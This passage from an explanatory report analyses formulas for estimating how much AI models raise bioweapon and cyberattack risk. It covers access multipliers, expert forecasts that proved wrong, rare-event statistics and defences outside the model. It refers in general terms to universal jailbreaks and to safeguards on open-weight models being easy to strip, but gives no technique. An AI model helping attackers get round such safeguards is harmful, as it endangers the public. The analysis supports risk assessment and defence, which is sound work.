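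Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That would be simpler than an evasion-cost curve, but it can't distinguish an attacker who gets in on the first day from one who gets in after two months.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets its multiplier at 1 for a model anyone can use through a public service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. As written, the multiplier applies to all harm that occurs with AI, including harm that would have occurred anyway. In the worked example, a multiplier of 0.1 would reduce the risk from 330 to 33, below the risk of 60 with no model, so the uplift would again be negative. Applying the multiplier only to the increase of 270 would avoid this problem.

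### How far to trust the inputs

All these models depend on experts' estimates, and some of those estimates have since turned out wrong. Most participants in an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

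Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the 2025 laboratory trial, expecting the models to help far more than they did. Parry, Williams and colleagues break the forecasts down by profession in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with models to complete the core tasks, and the median "superforecaster", a generalist with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. The true figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, so this doesn't establish that virologists are worse forecasters, but it shows that knowing the subject doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

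The two mistakes suggest that experts underestimated how fast models would gain knowledge and overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner in the lab, so a developer can't correct expert estimates by always raising them or always lowering them.

The trial's result only slightly lowered the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which models made novices five times as successful, their median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. It makes sense that risk would grow more slowly than laboratory success, because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid detection.

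The final estimate is almost impossible to check because the events are so rare. If the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, the chance of 50 years without one is 0.9985⁵⁰ ≈ 93%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance of 50 years without one is still 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, although the higher estimate implies almost seven times the yearly risk.

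The average harm per success is also hard to estimate because a few extreme events can dominate it. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic would kill, and most averages lay between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to 0.4–1.1 million. Disagreement about how likely these very rare epidemics are can therefore change the whole risk estimate by a factor of about three or four.

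The formula treats attempts as independent. If 10 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 10% chance of at least one success in a year and a 0.4% chance of two or more. If all 10 rely on the same jailbreak, there could instead be a 1% chance that they all succeed and a 99% chance that none do. Expected harm is 100 units in both cases, but ten attacks in one year could overwhelm hospitals that could cope with one. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may want to know the chance of harm above a certain size, which an average doesn't show.

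The basic formula also uses the same number of attempts in every scenario, so it leaves out newcomers unless the developer estimates attempts separately for each scenario. If releasing the safeguarded model raised attempts in the worked example from 10 to 15 a year, the risk would be 150 units and the uplift 90, more than double the original 40.

Developers can deal with uncertainty by choosing cautious values, but the safety margins multiply when those values are combined. If a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, its overall estimate becomes eight times as high, and an uplift of 40 becomes 320. Clymer and colleagues warn that such an evaluation may end up "crying wolf" and burden companies without good reason. If false alarms are common, people may also stop taking the warnings seriously.

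A high guess can also be less cautious than a low one, because experts who overestimate how well attackers do without the model underestimate its uplift. In the example, raising the no-model success rate of the most patient attackers from 3% to 5% halves the uplift from 40 to 20. Publishing a range of results with the assumptions behind each is more informative than combining the most cautious value of every input.

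### Reducing harm outside the model

Safeguards raise the evasion cost, but governments, companies and hospitals can change other terms in the formula. Faster detection of outbreaks and better stocks of protective equipment would lower the harm from each successful attempt. Screening orders of synthetic DNA could lower the chance of success, whether or not the attacker uses a model. For cyberattacks, AISI gives the example of protecting critical infrastructure, and cites a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to develop AI that finds and repairs software flaws.

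Suppose better preparation halves the harm per success in the worked example. The risk with no model falls from 60 to 30, and the risk with the safeguarded model falls from 100 to 50, which is below the original risk with no model. If a universal jailbreak later defeats the safeguards, the risk rises to 165 instead of 330. The preparation also protects against attackers who use another company's model or none at all.

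The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% in that case, compared with 0.3% in the baseline forecast. With protection against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the parameters of frontier models, and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The experts thus expected the measures together to remove about nine tenths of the increase. However, these forecasters have misjudged related questions, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from screening alone.

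The cybersecurity models cover defence in less detail. Murray and colleagues leave out new defensive measures because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their estimates could therefore be too high for organisations that use AI to repair their systems quickly.

A developer can add a classifier before it releases a model, while public-health systems and old industrial equipment may take years to improve. Those improvements also depend on organisations that the developer doesn't control and that may have no budget for them. A developer might count on defences that others have promised but not yet built, or use real improvements in those defences to justify weakening its own safeguards.

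For an open-weight model, however, evading the safeguards takes almost no effort soon after release, and no developer can make it harder again. The remaining ways to lower the risk are to deter people from attempting misuse, make their attempts more likely to fail and limit the damage when they succeed.
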